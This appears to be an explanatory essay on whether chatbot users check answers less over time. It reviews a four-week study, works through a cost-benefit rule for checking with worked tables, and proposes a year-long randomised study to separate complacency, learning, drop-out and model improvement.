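The conversations themselves give mixed evidence. Rani and colleagues counted phrases that suggest agreement with the chatbot, such as "that makes sense", and this measure rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the four weeks. They also counted challenging questions such as "are you sure", which are a weak kind of check. That measure rose from 12.8% to 17.7% and then fell to 15.6%, so participants challenged the chatbot at least as much at the end as at the start. In their discussion, the researchers nevertheless describe a shift from active questioning to passive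 agreement.

Accepting what this chatbot said was also a good policy. The researchers had removed six of their 55 news items because the system misjudged them, and they instructed it to argue for the correct answer. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and their accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot than before. A participant who stopped arguing after noticing that the chatbot kept being right would have judged its accuracy correctly. The experiment can't show whether that person would have kept agreeing with a chatbot that made mistakes.

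After each conversation, participants judged new items without help. Their accuracy on these items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fake items. Their accuracy at the start of a session fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. The difference suggests that much of the decline arose within each session, perhaps from tiredness, and that people partly recovered between sessions. No group did the same tasks without a chatbot, so the decline may have nothing to do with AI.

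The decline, if real, is more in the skill of spotting a fake than in the decision to check. Checking from memory depends on that skill, so a person could check as often as ever but catch fewer errors, which would mean a lower d in the rule.

### When checking less is the right choice

Under the rule p × d × L > c, sensible users might check less over time if models make fewer errors. In the opening hours example, Maria's two-minute check saved an expected 2.4 minutes at an error rate of 10%. If a better model lowers the error rate to 3%, the expected saving falls to 0.03 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.72 minutes, well below the two minutes the check takes, so she should stop checking.

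The next table shows what happens over 100 questions of this kind.

| Error rate | Does Maria check? | Minutes spent checking | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes lost to them | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 200 | 2 | 60 | 260 |
| 10% | No | 0 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| 3% | Yes | 200 | 0.6 | 18 | 218 |
| 3% | No | 0 | 3 | 90 | 90 |

If the model improves and Maria stops checking, her total falls from 260 minutes to 90, but she accepts three wrong answers instead of two. A study that counted only her checks or only the errors she accepted would suggest that she had become careless, although she had made the right choice.

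If she stops checking because she has grown used to a model that is still wrong 10% of the time, her total time rises from 260 minutes to 300. This is complacency, because p, her estimate of the error rate, has fallen while the actual rate has not. A log of her checks would look the same if the actual rate had fallen too.

When a model improves, users who adjust sensibly should stop checking safe, unimportant answers and keep checking the rest. If a wrong answer would set Maria back three hours instead of half an hour, a check still saves an expected 4.3 minutes at an error rate of 3%, so she should keep checking. The average error rate may also fall even if some kinds of answer, such as references, haven't improved.

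Users could also stop checking for a bad reason and be lucky. Someone who got bored with checking just as the model improved would do as well as someone who had tested the new version, until the bored user switched to a chatbot that made more errors.

Better models are unlikely to explain all the changes that Anthropic found in its logs. Among the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. If greater capability were the only cause, the time should have jumped whenever a new model came out. It rose smoothly across releases, which CFA UK's copy of the findings describes as a sign that there were other causes. The Decoder suggests that these included users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and steady improvements to the product. But users may take weeks to notice a better model, which would smooth out the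 jumps. Working time also measures only how long people leave an agent alone, so it doesn't show whether they check its work afterwards.

### A study that could separate the explanations

To separate the effects of complacency, learning, drop-out and better models, researchers would have to recruit people before they start using a chatbot and follow them for perhaps a year. They would measure participants' trust at the start, before the chatbot's answers could affect it. They would record which pages participants open, and sometimes ask whether they compared an answer with what they already knew, since a browser log wouldn't show that.

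The most important step would be to assign people at random either to keep the same version of the model all year or to get each new version as it came out. Nobody should know which group they are in, because news of an upgrade could by itself make people check less. If checking falls only in the group with upgrades, better models are probably the reason. Some people, also chosen at random, should start six months late. Beginners and experienced users in the same group would then be using the same model on any given day, and they wouldn't differ in how eager they had been to start.

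The researchers would also add a few harmless errors to the answers, at the same rate for everyone, and correct them afterwards. Some would be errors that chatbots often make, such as invented references, and others would be errors they rarely make. The researchers can be sure only of the errors they planted, so they would use those to measure whether people who check less also miss more. The rate would have to be low, because the added errors could give people a good reason to check. Adding errors to 2% of answers, for example, would raise an error rate of 3% to about 5%.

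For people who keep the same model all year, the explanations lead to different results:

| Explanation | Each person's checking | Checks on error-prone answers | Planted errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Falls | Fall along with the rest | Rise |
| Learning | Falls on safe answers | Hold steady or rise | Hold steady or fall |
| Drop-out | No change | No change | No change |
| Better models | No change | No change | No change |

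If the people who check most are the ones who stop using the chatbot, the group's average rate of checking falls even though no individual checks less. To detect this, researchers would have to keep in touch with people who stop using the chatbot, ask them why they stopped, and count how often they had checked its answers. People who stop using the chatbot can remain in the study, and data are lost only if they leave it.

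Such a study would need hundreds of people. Suppose checking falls by ten percentage points more in one group than in the other, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 30 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 140 people in each group at the end. Rani and colleagues lost 28 of 105 participants in four weeks. At that dropout rate, researchers would have to recruit about 190 people per group, and they would probably lose more over a whole year.
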